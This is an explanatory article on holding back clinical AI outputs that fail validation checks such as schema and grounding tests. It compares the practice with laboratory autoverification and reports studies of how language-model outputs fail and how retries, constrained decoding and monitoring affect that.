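# Quarantining AI outputs that fail validation in clinical workflows

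## What it means to quarantine an AI output

Quarantining an AI output in clinical software means holding it where it cannot affect a patient's care until a person or a defined rule determines what happens to it. Clinical laboratories already hold automated test results similarly. Hospitals now use AI to sort incoming patients, interpret images and plan care. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns in an issue brief that these tools can produce outputs that look plausible but are clinically inappropriate, and that a hospital's existing safety systems may miss them. A quarantine can catch some of these outputs if a check can identify them and someone deals with the outputs it holds.

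### One output, from start to finish

A radiologist's report on a patient's chest CT scan mentions a small nodule (a rounded spot, usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer) in the right lung but doesn't give its size. A language model, software that generates text, uses the report to fill in the hospital's follow-up list and generates the entry "lung nodule, 9 mm, follow-up in three months". Before the entry reaches the list, a second program searches the report for a 9 mm measurement and finds none.

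The software sends the task back to the model with the reason for the failure. The second attempt also contains 9 mm, so the software stops retrying. It stores the output where it can't reach the follow-up list, records which check failed and when, and puts the patient on a radiologist's worklist. That afternoon the radiologist opens the scan, measures the nodule at 5 mm, enters the size and sets the follow-up herself. She closes the event as "corrected".

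The patient in this example is invented, but models do make this kind of error. *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (2025) lists a close parallel, in which a model enters 4 mm for the width of the pancreatic duct when the radiology report does not mention duct size. In *RESPClinBench* (2026), a set of test cases from respiratory medicine, 31.85% of the answers on managing lung nodules contained imaging descriptions that the images did not support. Only 8.16% of answers posed a serious medical risk, so most of the invented descriptions were probably not dangerous. A check that tests only for missing support will also quarantine answers whose invented descriptions are harmless.

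### Release, retry, quarantine and disposition

The software releases an output that passes every check. If an output fails, the software can have the model try again or put the output in quarantine. A quarantine event ends with a recorded decision, called a disposition. A person or a rule releases the output, corrects it, rejects it, or has the work redone by hand.

Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, describe a strict version of this path. Their system, CLEAR-Med, answers questions about a table of 532 infant records by writing a database query and putting the result into words. It then checks the draft using fixed rules and a second language model, and accepts it, asks for one repair, or abstains. The second model can only send back an instruction, not a corrected number, after which the system writes a new query,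 runs it and repeats all the checks. If the second attempt also fails, the system explicitly refuses to answer and gives codes for the reasons. In testing, the part that writes the drafts answered 83 of 125 questions correctly (66.4%), so about a third of the drafts needed catching. Dehkalani and colleagues have not yet tested the checking stage, so it is not known how many of those drafts it would catch.

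The limit on retries matters because each retry is another chance for a wrong draft to pass the check. Suppose a model keeps getting a case wrong, and one wrong draft in twenty passes by luck. The chance that a wrong draft gets through is about 10% with two attempts and about 40% with ten.

### Why hold an output at all

If a hospital deleted outputs that fail validation, nobody could count the failures or find out later what the model had produced, and the patient's unfinished task might be lost along with the output.

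It could also show the output with a warning, but a busy doctor could still copy "9 mm" into a letter. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a control layer for AI that coordinates care, points out that human review depends on attention and often leaves no structured record of the reviewer's reasons. Human review is also open to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. The proposed layer checks each step before it is carried out, and can approve it, send it back for revision, veto it or escalate it to a person.

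A low confidence score is weaker still, because it is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and an invented measurement can come with a high score. IHE, a body that writes specifications for how hospital systems exchange data, calls confidence estimation an area of ongoing research (IHE, 2022). Some models can produce a statistically sound score, some only a rough ranking, and some nothing at all. IHE also mentions that radiologists might set their displays to hide results below a chosen score, in which case the person at the screen could not tell a hidden result from a deleted one.

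### Schema checks, anchor checks and failing closed

A schema check tests whether an output has the required fields and data types, uses allowed values, and is internally consistent. For example, "Finding: lung nodule; size: 9 mm; follow-up: 3 months" passes, but "Finding: lung nodule; size: 9 mm; follow-up: soon" fails because the follow-up field needs a length of time. The 9 mm measurement passes even if the model invented it, because its format is valid.

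Even so, checks of this kind stop many faulty calls. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RadOnc-Agent*, built a system in which a language model calls 26 software functions for radiotherapy, with schema and identity checks before each call. In 1,560 test runs, the request lacked a necessary input. The model tried to go ahead anyway in 44 of them, and the checks blocked all 44. In another 360 runs, the identifiers did not match. No mismatched call went out with the checks on, but 343 (95.28%) did when the checks were bypassed. This shows that little else in the system would have stopped them. The 95% does not show how often mismatches happen in practice, because all 360 runs contained a deliberate one.

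An anchor check tests whether each claimed finding points to a passage, image location or stored value that exists in the patient's record and supports it. If the report contains the words "5 mm nodule in the right upper lobe", the output "lung nodule, 5 mm" passes with a pointer to those words, while "lung nodule, 9 mm" fails.

"Anchor check" is not a settled term. Researchers more often use "grounding", which is what *VERGE* (2026) calls its test of whether quoted evidence comes from the clinical note. *EviGround-CT* (Li, Ni and Li, 2026) ties sentences in a generated report to places in the CT scan and calls this "evidence-supported verification". Other work uses "attribution" or "verifiability", and Wu and colleagues require a "source pointer" for every claim.

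The definition requires that a supporting passage exist and that it actually support the finding, and the second requirement is harder to meet. A note can contain the words "rectal bleeding" in a sentence about the patient's father, so *VERGE* separately tests whether a passage supports the finding for this patient. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured the gap on a related task, in which fourteen language models answered 222 made-up clinical questions and had to back each claim with a word-for-word quote from a treatment guideline. Claude Opus 5 supplied such quotes for 98.0% of its claims but fully substantiated only 37.1% of them, so checking only that the quotes exist would have passed nearly all of its claims.

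A system that fails closed releases nothing when a check fails, is missing or cannot run. Suppose the output "lung nodule, 5 mm" is correct. The software releases it if both checks run and pass, but holds it if the program behind the anchor check is offline, because nobody has established that it is correct. A system that fails open would release it even then. CLEAR-Med also fails closed when its own checker has a fault, abstaining if the second model is unavailable or returns a garbled verdict. Dehkalani and colleagues prove that, under this rule, every answer the system gives has the properties its checks encode, provided the checks are sound. The proof does not cover clinical judgements that no check encodes.

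Failing closed has an obvious cost. When the checker breaks down, every output stops, and each one belongs to a patient.

### The output can wait, but the patient may not

A held output can sit in storage for a month without harm, but the diverted case, meaning the patient's case that now needs human handling, may be urgent, as when a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) is suspected. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* (Abed, Hergan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which emergency physicians wanted a first reading of the scan within 20 minutes, while heads of radiology departments accepted 60. Reviewing quarantined outputs once a day would be too slow for these cases.

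*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a trial of fracture-detection AI, specifies that when the software does not process an X-ray, the patient follows the standard care pathway and the trial logs the event centrally. This simple approach works because clinicians read every X-ray anyway, but it works less well once staff rely on the AI to decide what they look at first.

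Abed and colleagues studied such a case at University Hospital Salzburg, where a commercial program searches CT scans for lung clots and alerts radiologists so they can move scans with suspected clots up the worklist. The program did not analyse 13 of 59 scans (22%) in a three-week sample from autumn 2021, or 6 of 46 (13%) in April 2022. The reasons included poor image quality and mismatched names or dates. At least two of the unanalysed scans in the earlier sample showed clots, as did one in the later sample. Those scans triggered no alert and stayed in their usual place in the worklist. The samples are small, and some of the failures came from the hospital's own data. For comparison, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of programs that look for bleeding in the brain, reports technical failure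 rates of 1.9% to 5.2%.

### When no result looks like a normal result

The Salzburg worklist highlights positive scans in colour and adds a pop-up message. On a list that marks only positives, a plain row can mean either that the program found nothing or that it never analysed the scan. A tired radiologist could easily mistake an unanalysed scan for a negative one, and a quarantine adds to the danger because it deliberately removes results.

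Under IHE's specification, software should store a negative result explicitly, for example "pulmonary embolism not suspected", so that the radiologist can tell a clear scan from an unanalysed one. The specification also distinguishes processing that failed, was not attempted, or finished only in part. But it records failed and unattempted processing as workflow status, outside the clinical results. Hospital systems do not usually keep those status records for long after the task ends, and whether the radiologist sees them depends on additional software.

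Partial results are easy to misread, because "nothing found" on two of the four standard breast images could leave a whole breast unexamined. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes monthly monitoring that counts studies with no AI output separately from studies in which the model analysed only one, two or three of the four images. If either category exceeds 10% of studies in a month, the monitors advise the developer to investigate.

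In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a draft for consultation, treats an "image analysis is complete" notice as essential for patient safety. It also asks for AI platforms to list which abnormalities they checked for, so that nobody assumes a scan cleared for brain haemorrhage has also been cleared for skull fracture. The notice moves the scan onto the human reader's worklist. If the analysis never finishes, no notice arrives, so the scan needs another way onto the list, such as a time limit.

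### Mass failure and quiet drift

One held output may be a fluke. The pattern across many outputs can reveal a fault that no single case would.

Suppose an overnight update to the hospital's record system strips the measurements out of CT reports. The next morning, almost every output that includes a size fails its anchor check. This is a mass failure, meaning that a large share of outputs suddenly fail their checks or never arrive. The quarantine fills up, and somebody will probably notice. If the update instead cuts the connection altogether, no outputs arrive to be checked and the quarantine stays empty. The hospital can detect that failure only if it knows how many outputs it should have received.

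Quiet drift is a decline in quality that raises the quarantine rate (the share of outputs held) slowly or not at all, because the worse outputs still pass. For example, suppose a clinic joins the hospital and its radiologists mention nodules late in their reports, where the model tends to overlook them. The outputs still have all their fields, and every size in them appears in the report. The anchor check can't detect a nodule that the model leaves out. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the same Royal College, lists software updates, new patient groups and different scanners among the reasons performance changes, and warns that a shift in patients can matter even when the AI hasn't changed. It advises departments to compare AI outputs regularly with a reference such as pathology results. For outputs that have passed their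 checks, this means people review a random selection, called an audit sample, to estimate how many are wrong. The rise in failures that should set off an alarm can be calculated, and depends on how many failures are normal.

To judge any quarantine, whether it holds laboratory results or a language model's proposals, it helps to ask what it holds, what it records, who notices a pattern and who takes the case. For the invented nodule, the software held the proposed list entry, the record showed the failed check and the correction, and a radiologist took the case the same afternoon. But nobody in the example had the job of noticing if forty other patients had received invented sizes that week. In its monitoring guidance, the College asks each department to name a person for that job.

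## Clinical laboratories: holding automated test results for review

Hospital laboratories held back doubtful machine outputs long before language models existed. In a process called autoverification, software checks an analyser's blood test results against the laboratory's rules. If a result breaks no rule, the software releases it to the patient's record. Otherwise, it holds the result for a specialist. The rules are fixed statements joined by AND and OR, and usually involve no AI, so identical inputs always lead to the same decision.

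Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes a system of this kind at a 535-bed university hospital in Turkey, whose laboratory runs around 270,000 tests a month. The system checks each result against all the rules at the same time. If a result breaks any rule, the system holds it and sends it to a specialist, who can see which rule it broke.

### What the rules check

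The examples below follow the rules in Çinpolat's laboratory.

| Rule type | A result the software would hold |
|---|---|
| Quality control | Any result from a test that has just given a wrong reading for a control sample, whose value the laboratory already knows |
| Instrument flag | A result that arrives with a warning that the sample has clotted |
| Sample condition | Potassium from a sample with many burst red blood cells, which distort the measurement |
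| Measuring range | A result too high for the analyser to measure without diluting the sample |
| Limits | Sodium outside the normal range |
| Critical value | Potassium so abnormal that the patient may need urgent treatment |
| Consistency | Direct bilirubin higher than total bilirubin, which includes it |
| Delta check | Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, that differs by more than 17.9% from the patient's result in the past 90 days |

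Laboratories hold some results that may well be correct, such as critical values, so that a person tells the clinician. In the Croatian guidance, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025) recommend that staff validate critical values by hand and report them immediately. If staff treated every held result as rejected, they would delay the most urgent ones.

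Consistency rules can also catch a contaminated sample that the analyser has measured correctly. Some blood tubes contain a potassium salt of EDTA, an additive that stops clotting by binding calcium. If a little of it gets into the wrong tube, potassium rises and calcium falls in that sample. Çinpolat's laboratory therefore holds a potassium result above 7 mmol/L if calcium in the same sample is below 8 mg/dL.

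The delta check needs a threshold, because a healthy person's results vary from one test to the next. Many laboratories use the reference change value (RCV), the percentage change that ordinary variation would rarely produce:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the analyser's own variation and CV_I is the natural variation within one person, both in percent. The formula includes √2 because both the old and the new result vary. Z sets how strict the check is, and at 1.96 about 5% of patients whose condition hasn't changed would still exceed the RCV. For thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a CV_A of 7.1% and a CV_I of 21.2%, which produce an RCV of 62%. A rise in a patient's TSH from 2.0 to 3.5 is a 75% change, so the software holds the result even though 3.5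 is a normal value.

The delta check is mainly meant to catch samples from the wrong patient or samples diluted by a drip. It works best for substances that vary little within a person but a lot between people. Rimac and colleagues report that creatinine varies by 4.4% within a person and 16.2% between people, so another patient's blood will often stand out. For potassium the figures are 3.9% and 5.3%, so a swapped sample could easily look normal.

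A delta check needs an earlier result, which a new patient doesn't have. Gao and colleagues look back 60 days, and only 62% of the repeat tests in their data fell within that period. When there is no recent result, the software skips the delta check and can still release the new result, so this check fails open. Other checks fail closed, such as the one in Çinpolat's software that holds a result if the analyser can't determine the sample's condition. Rimac and colleagues would also hold a result if the patient's age or sex is missing. Anyone designing a quarantine has to decide for each check whether to hold a result when the information it needs is missing.

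### The CLSI guidelines

Most of these systems follow two guidelines from the non-profit Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006), or AUTO10, explains how to design, validate and update the rules. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019), or AUTO15, adds advice for fields such as chemistry and blood clotting. CLSI has archived AUTO10 but still considers it technically valid, and in June 2025 it reaffirmed AUTO15 without revision.

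Neither guideline sets numerical limits, because patients and instruments differ between laboratories. Marquardt and colleagues warn that rule sets bought from a vendor can be ineffective and "potentially dangerous" for the same reason. They do insist that any flag for an instrument malfunction must stop autoverification, though a flag that only marks a result as high need not.

AUTO15 does not cover anatomic pathology, in which a doctor interprets tissue under a microscope. Much of the work that clinical AI does is closer to interpreting tissue than to measuring sodium.

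### What two laboratories found

Gao and colleagues built their rules from 1.2 million thyroid results at Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. They first tested the software on 503 simulated cases, and it held all 307 that it should have. They then ran it for five days on 5,913 real specimens, of which 4,540 (76.8%) passed. Senior technologists reviewed a random sample of 151 specimens that had passed and found none that the software should have held.

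That result doesn't rule out an error rate near 2%. If 2% of the passed specimens had been wrong, a random sample of 151 would still have contained no errors about one time in twenty. In general, when reviewers find no errors in *n* random cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is about 2%. In the next three months of routine use, the software passed 43,224 of 57,488 specimens (75.2%). At an error rate of 2%, about 860 of those would have been wrong. The true number may be zero, but the review was too small to show that. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the technologists would have had to review 3,000 passed specimens without finding an error.

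The review also had no way to detect a wrong value that looks plausible, because a technologist would pass it too.

The software held about a quarter of specimens, and some of those holds were unnecessary. Staff reviewed 381 specimens held during routine use and found that 36 (9.4%) had been held only because a value was slightly outside limits that were too narrow. After the laboratory adjusted the limits, the pass rate rose by 2.6 percentage points to 77.8%. Gao and colleagues report that the median time to a result fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes. The rise in the pass rate is too small to explain most of that drop, so the 122.1-minute figure may date from before autoverification began.

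The recorded reasons for holds can also mislead, because a log that keeps only the first broken rule undercounts the later ones. After the adjustment, limits accounted for 70% of holds and delta checks for 26%. The ten rules on implausible combinations of thyroid results accounted for only 0.4% of holds, or fewer than one in a thousand of all specimens. In an earlier week, the same ten rules had flagged 75 of 5,668 specimens (1.3%). The software applies its rules in sequence and these come last, so an earlier rule has probably already stopped most specimens with implausible combinations.

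In Çinpolat's laboratory, the software released 71% of individual results but only 21% of tubes, because one tube can serve many tests and a single held result stops it from counting as fully verified. If each test independently had a 71% chance of passing, all five tests on a five-test tube would pass only 18% of the time. An AI output with many fields has the same problem, and its designers must decide whether one bad field should hold back the rest.

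Autoverification cut the median time to a result from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. The share of results that missed the laboratory's time targets (75 minutes for emergency tests, 240 for routine ones) fell only from 6.4% to 5.8%, perhaps because held results still have to wait for a specialist. The study compared one month before the change with one month after, so other differences between the two months could explain part of the improvement.

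### Testing the rules before they go live

Rimac and colleagues recommend testing the software in two phases, during which it releases no results by itself. In the first phase, staff enter simulated cases with values just below, exactly at and just above every limit. In the second, they compare the software's decisions on real results with people's decisions. The most important cases are those that the software passes but a person would hold.

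The first phase catches mistakes that are hard to see in daily use. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*, tested 833 rules at a Chinese laboratory group and deleted 51 that did not work. Human error caused 63% of the failures. One rule never gave a warning because someone had typed a letter in the wrong case. Without a deliberate test, staff could easily assume that no result had needed a warning.

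For the second phase, Jin and colleagues' software keeps a count for each test, which goes up by one every time staff issue a report that the software would have passed. Automatic release begins only when the count reaches a target, such as 3,000. If someone corrects a report that the software had passed, and the cause is a bad or missing rule, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops. A hospital could use the same method for AI outputs, because the method needs only a record of what people changed.

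The laboratory group also says it has issued over 3.5 million reports automatically since 2019 without a clinical complaint. A doctor who receives a plausible wrong result has no reason to complain, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that fewer than one report in a million contains an error. The 3/*n* rule would give that bound only if somebody had checked each report and found no errors.

The amount of testing varies. The Chinese standard that Jin and colleagues cite sets a minimum of three months of testing, 50,000 reports, or both, followed by a smaller check every year. Çinpolat's laboratory tested for about six months and evaluated about 1.3 million results. During that time, small changes in voltage or water conductivity slightly altered some electrolyte results (salts such as sodium and potassium). The altered values stayed within the limits and passed the delta checks, so the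 software kept approving them until a person noticed. The laboratory then narrowed the limits. Çinpolat did not compare human and automatic decisions for every sample, so the rate of wrongly accepted results is unknown.

### When to switch it off

A laboratory must suspend autoverification when it can no longer trust the incoming results or the rules used to check them. A failed control sample should trigger the suspension automatically. For other faults, Rimac and colleagues ask for a way to stop autoverification at any moment.

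FHS's *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Process* (2017) allows any technician in the hospital group to switch off automatic release for an analyser. The instructions for switching off a test method include typing a reason. FHS's older *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Validation Form* (2003) records whether the fault lay in the test method, the instrument or the software, when automatic release stopped and restarted, and which specimens staff used to check that it worked again. While automatic release is off, people must review every result, so the laboratory needs enough staff to do it.

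*2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update* (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021) presents a requirement from the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories. Each laboratory must keep a current record of its autoverification rules in enough detail to cope with a system failure.

### Finding drift when every result passes

Laboratories run control samples only at set times and may release hundreds of patients' results in between. Controls are good at revealing large, sudden errors, but *Clustering of patient-derived laboratory data* warns that the slow effects of an ageing reagent or worn part can long remain too small for controls to detect.

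Patient-based real-time quality control fills this gap by monitoring patients' results as a group. Suppose potassium averages 4.2 mmol/L among a laboratory's outpatients, and an analyser starts to read 0.2 too high. A patient with a true value of 4.3 gets a result of 4.5, which is normal and passes. But the average of the last 50 patients rises from 4.2 to about 4.4. If individual patients typically differ from the average by 0.4, an average of 50 typically varies by only 0.4/√50, or about 0.06. The shift of 0.2 is more than three times that, so it stands out. The laboratory recalculates this moving average with each new patient. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which adds up small excesses over time, can serve the same purpose.

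Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, monitor delta checks instead of the result values. Their software scores each patient's creatinine result as +1 if it has risen by more than the reference change value (RCV) of 19% since the previous result, −1 if it has fallen by more than that, and 0 otherwise. It adds up the scores of the last 20 patients who have an earlier result. An alarm goes off when the total is above +7 or below −6 (+35% or −30% of 20) three times in a row.

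To test this, they added a 15% error to real results. Patients whose creatinine hadn't changed would show a change of about 15% and still pass, but those whose creatinine had already risen a little would fail, and the total would climb. The alarm went off after a median of 34 patients for upward errors and 29 for downward errors, or 18 minutes in both cases. It missed 4 of the 110 simulated errors.

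It also went off in 8 of 55 batches with no added error. Those batches came from a single week, so staff would face roughly one false alarm a day. Yilmaz and colleagues chose the alarm limits using the same simulations they used to measure performance, so the method may do worse elsewhere.

A change in patients can look like a change in the instrument, for example if a kidney clinic sends all its samples in one morning. To reduce this problem, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*, group hospital departments with similar creatinine results and compare three measuring systems. Çinpolat's laboratory had no patient-based control, which Çinpolat considers a shortcoming, particularly for electrolytes, where the software had approved altered results.

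### Which AI tasks have an equivalent

In the opinion piece *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence*, Raymond (2026), a pathologist, argues that hospitals should manage clinical AI as they manage an analyser, with validation, regular controls and limits that trigger action. But Raymond also argues that an analyser's error is a number, so staff can question it and repeat the test, whereas an AI system can give a wrong answer in confident, well-organised prose.

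A laboratory has control samples of known value and can measure the same specimen again, two advantages that are hard to reproduce for AI.

Some AI tasks allow controls. A hospital could keep fifty old CT reports on which radiologists have agreed the nodule sizes, and run them through its language model every morning. It could do the same with stored scans for a program that looks for blood clots. This would reveal a faulty software update within a day, but not that a new clinic had started to send reports in a different style, because the fifty reports would stay the same. Laboratory controls have a similar weakness. *Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that commercial control material lacks some characteristics of patient samples.

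Controls are less useful for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as drafting a care plan. A hospital can still check parts of the plan, for instance whether it mentions a known drug allergy, but has no stored value to compare with the whole plan.

Rerunning a test is harder to copy with a language model. An example in AUTO10 repeats a doubtful pair of kidney tests on a different instrument. This works because the specimen still contains the true amount and the second instrument is unlikely to have the same fault. A language model that reads the same report twice may well repeat its mistake, as it did with the invented 9 mm nodule. A different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. The closest equivalent to a fresh measurement is for someone to check the source, as the radiologist did when she measured the nodule on the scan.

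Staff can check an AI output against its source only if the source still exists. A scan usually stays on file. But if an AI tool writes a note from a recorded consultation and the clinic then deletes the recording, staff can check the note only against the memories of the people who were there.

In Çinpolat's laboratory, if a result fails its first check, every repeat of that test goes to a specialist, even if the repeat passes. Repeating a test therefore does not increase the chance that a wrong result is released automatically. AI systems could adopt this rule unchanged.

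## Schema checks: how language-model outputs fail them

A language model writes free text, whereas a laboratory analyser reports a number in a fixed format. Other software can use the model's text only if it has the right structure, so developers usually ask for JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a named field, such as `"size_mm": 5`.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), Verma studied how outputs fail schema checks. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models made 3,997 attempts to fill in a schema, and 1,126 (28.2%) failed. The questions came from two public collections, one on general knowledge and one on company finances, and none were clinical. Verma stated the schema in the prompt and checked each reply afterwards, but didn't test the vendor modes that enforce a schema while the model writes.

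### The validate-and-retry loop

Verma's software works as follows:

1. It sends the model the task and the schema, and asks for JSON and nothing else.
2. The model replies.
3. Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared rules, tries to read the reply as JSON and checks each field's type, length, format and allowed values.
4. If every field passes, Pydantic runs any checks that compare one field with another.
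5. If a check fails, the software sends the model its own reply with the error message and asks for a corrected version.
6. After three failed retries, the software gives up. In a hospital, it would quarantine the output at this point.

Each run in the study had three stages, each with its own schema. Of 2,896 first attempts, 704 (24%) failed, but retries fixed 679 of these, so 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages. A hospital that counted only the runs that still failed after retries would see 25 failures, or 2.6%. If a model update made first attempts much worse, retries might fix most of the additional failures, and the quarantine rate would barely change. Tracking the share of first attempts that fail would reveal the problem sooner.

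### How outputs fail

The table shows the cause that Verma recorded for each failed attempt, with invented clinical examples.

| Failure | Number | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting marks around the JSON | 681 | A nodule entry with three backticks before and after it, which chat programs use to display code |
| Text or list outside its length limits | 263 | A 320-character comment in a field that allows 250 |
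| Wrong pattern | 126 | "5_fluorouracil", where a drug identifier has to start with a letter |
| Schema in place of an answer | 38 | "size_mm: a number in millimetres", with no size |
| Introductory text | 9 | "Here is the follow-up entry:", followed by the entry |
| Value not on the allowed list | 8 | "soon", where the field allows only 3, 6 or 12 months |
| Unreadable reply | 1 | An empty reply |

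One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accounts for 878 of the failures, and the failure rate without it is 9.3%. Three other models failed at similar rates, between 13.6% and 16.0%, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mini mostly broke the identifier pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote too much, and GPT-4o mostly returned the schema. Each problem needs a different fix, so a hospital that tracks only the overall rate won't know what to change.

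Sometimes the schema is at fault. Sonnet 4.6's overlong answers had 417 to 500 characters against a limit of 400, so a limit of 500 would have let them through. One model turned a street address into the identifier "888_7th_avenue", which matches the address but breaks the rule that identifiers must start with a letter. The rule in the table would reject a common chemotherapy drug for the same reason.

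Outputs fail more often when the schema is large. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on extracting data from long documents. None produced a valid output for a schema with 369 fields. Newer models may do better, but a hospital that wants a model to fill in a very long form should test the model on that form.

*Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) reports a test of a similar loop on clinical material. Three small models that can run on a hospital's own computers each answered 320 made-up cases, and 106 of the 960 outputs failed. In 102 of these, the first fault was a value that was not on the allowed list or had the wrong format. For example, a model wrote "BD" for twice a day where the schema accepted only "BID", or "CPT_74140" where a billing system expects the bare code 74140.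 The first retry fixed 77 outputs, the second fixed 19 and the third fixed none, which left ten for a person to handle. Since each retry adds some risk, there was little reason to allow the third.

### The error behind the error

Formatting marks around an output can hide other errors. Verma removed the marks from all 681 wrapped outputs and checked them again, and only 48.0% passed. The other 354 broke a second rule, nearly always a length limit. The original error message didn't show this because Pydantic can't check the fields of a reply it can't parse.

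A model might wrap a nodule entry in formatting marks and also write a 320-character comment where the limit is 250. The first error message reports only that the reply is not valid JSON. The model's second attempt keeps the marks and gets the same message. The error message identifies the overlong comment only after the model removes the marks on its third attempt, which leaves one attempt to shorten the comment.

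Haiku 4.5 ran out of attempts in 24 cases. In each case, its first and last replies broke the same length limit. In 23 of the 24, the model received the length error only once before its final attempt.

Verma recommends removing the marks before checking the fields, so that the first error message identifies the real fault. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, but Verma did not test whether the models would then succeed more often. It wouldn't always help, since GPT-4o mini once used up all its retries even though every message specified the pattern it had to follow.

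The 48.0% is not a reliable estimate for other models, because Haiku 4.5 produced 640 of the 681 wrapped outputs. More than half of those had a hidden second fault, compared with 4 of 41 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### What the log should keep

For each failed attempt, the log should keep the raw output, the first error and any errors that remain after an automatic repair. A log that keeps only the first error misses any faults hidden behind it, as probably happened with the thyroid laboratory's last rules. The first error is still needed because, once the output is repaired, the remaining errors don't show that a model has stopped following its formatting instructions.

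A partial log can also make an improvement look like a new problem. Verma compared Haiku 4.5's usual prompt with one that included examples of correct and incorrect formatting. Formatting marks appeared in 49.0% of attempts with the usual prompt and 25.0% with the new one, but the share that failed visibly on length was 14.4% with the usual prompt and 22.7% with the new one. When Verma also counted the length faults hidden behind formatting marks, the totals were almost the same, at 37.8% and 36.9%. An engineer who saw only the visible failures might conclude that the new prompt made the model write more. The comparison was small and the two sets of questions did not match, so it doesn't show which prompt is better.

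A hospital can also use stored raw outputs to test a schema change before adopting it. Verma rechecked 178 stored outputs from Sonnet 4.6 with higher length limits. Failures fell from 28 to 10, and no valid output became invalid. Because the outputs were unchanged, the new limits must have caused the whole difference. The test system in *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes this kind of comparison easy by storing the raw output, the result of reading it and the result of checking the answer separately.

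### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents structural failures while the model is writing. A language model writes its reply in small pieces of text called tokens, scoring every possible next token at each step. The software rules out tokens that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. The model therefore can't write "about 5" in a field that accepts only a number, or put formatting marks around the JSON.

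In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested two tools of this kind on five small models, using 14 non-clinical tasks. Without the tools, four of the models had eight failures between them, each producing valid output on 78.6% to 92.9% of the tasks. With either tool, every output was valid. Some of the content also improved. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and when the tools forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct.

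Some content was still wrong. One task required a web search and an email, but one model requested only the search. Its output was valid because the schema required at least one action. Another model requested both, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Constrained decoding could hide failures that a schema check would otherwise catch. Suppose a CT report mentions a nodule without giving its size, and the schema accepts only a number in the size field. An unconstrained model might write "not stated", which would fail the check and send the case to a radiologist. A constrained model would have to invent a number, which would pass. The schema therefore needs a way to record that a value is missing, or the quarantine rate could fall while the outputs get worse.

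A hospital still has to check the finished output, partly because the tools make mistakes. A search reported in *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar, one of the two tools Chavan used, accepted output that broke the original schema.

The other reason is that some rules compare fields. An entry may list three nodules but give the count as two, or set a follow-up date earlier than the scan. Each value is acceptable by itself. The schemas these tools enforce generally can't express such comparisons, so a separate program has to make them once the output is complete.

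In Verma's study, none of the 2,875 attempts that reached the cross-field checks failed them. But the checks were simple, such as whether a count matched the length of a list, and the prompt had described them all. The other 1,122 attempts had already failed for another reason, so nobody knows how many of them also contained contradictions. Clinical contradictions may be harder for a model to avoid, and the checks take very little computation.

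### When software can repair an output

*CLAIRE* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) tested automatic correction on healthcare administration forms, such as requests for an insurer to approve treatment. In the stress test, some source records contained deliberate errors, such as an invalid provider number or two dates in the wrong order. The correct values were stored separately. A form counted as a success only if every field was right. The table shows the success rates for two small language models.

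| What the model received | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Field labels only | 23% | 29% |
| Schema, with repeated rounds | 48% | 84% |
| Schema and stored corrections | 90% | 84% |

With labels only, the smaller model still filled in 78% of the fields correctly, but a single wrong field failed the whole form. Its score rose from 48% to 90% when it was given the right answers to the deliberate errors, so the rise isn't evidence that the model can work out corrections itself. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the margin of error on the 90% is about six percentage points either way.

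The full system, which used fixed rules to fill in and check the forms, reached 100%. The rules determined every value and the model's replies controlled nothing, so this result doesn't show that a language model can complete forms perfectly. Keerthana and Gupta also chose errors that their rules could detect, and all the records were synthetic.

Removing the checking stage cut the system's success rate on the stress test from 100% to 50%. When the researchers removed some of the stored corrections and other required information, the system blocked the affected forms (31.4% of 2,000 attempts) and left them for staff, without ever guessing a missing value.

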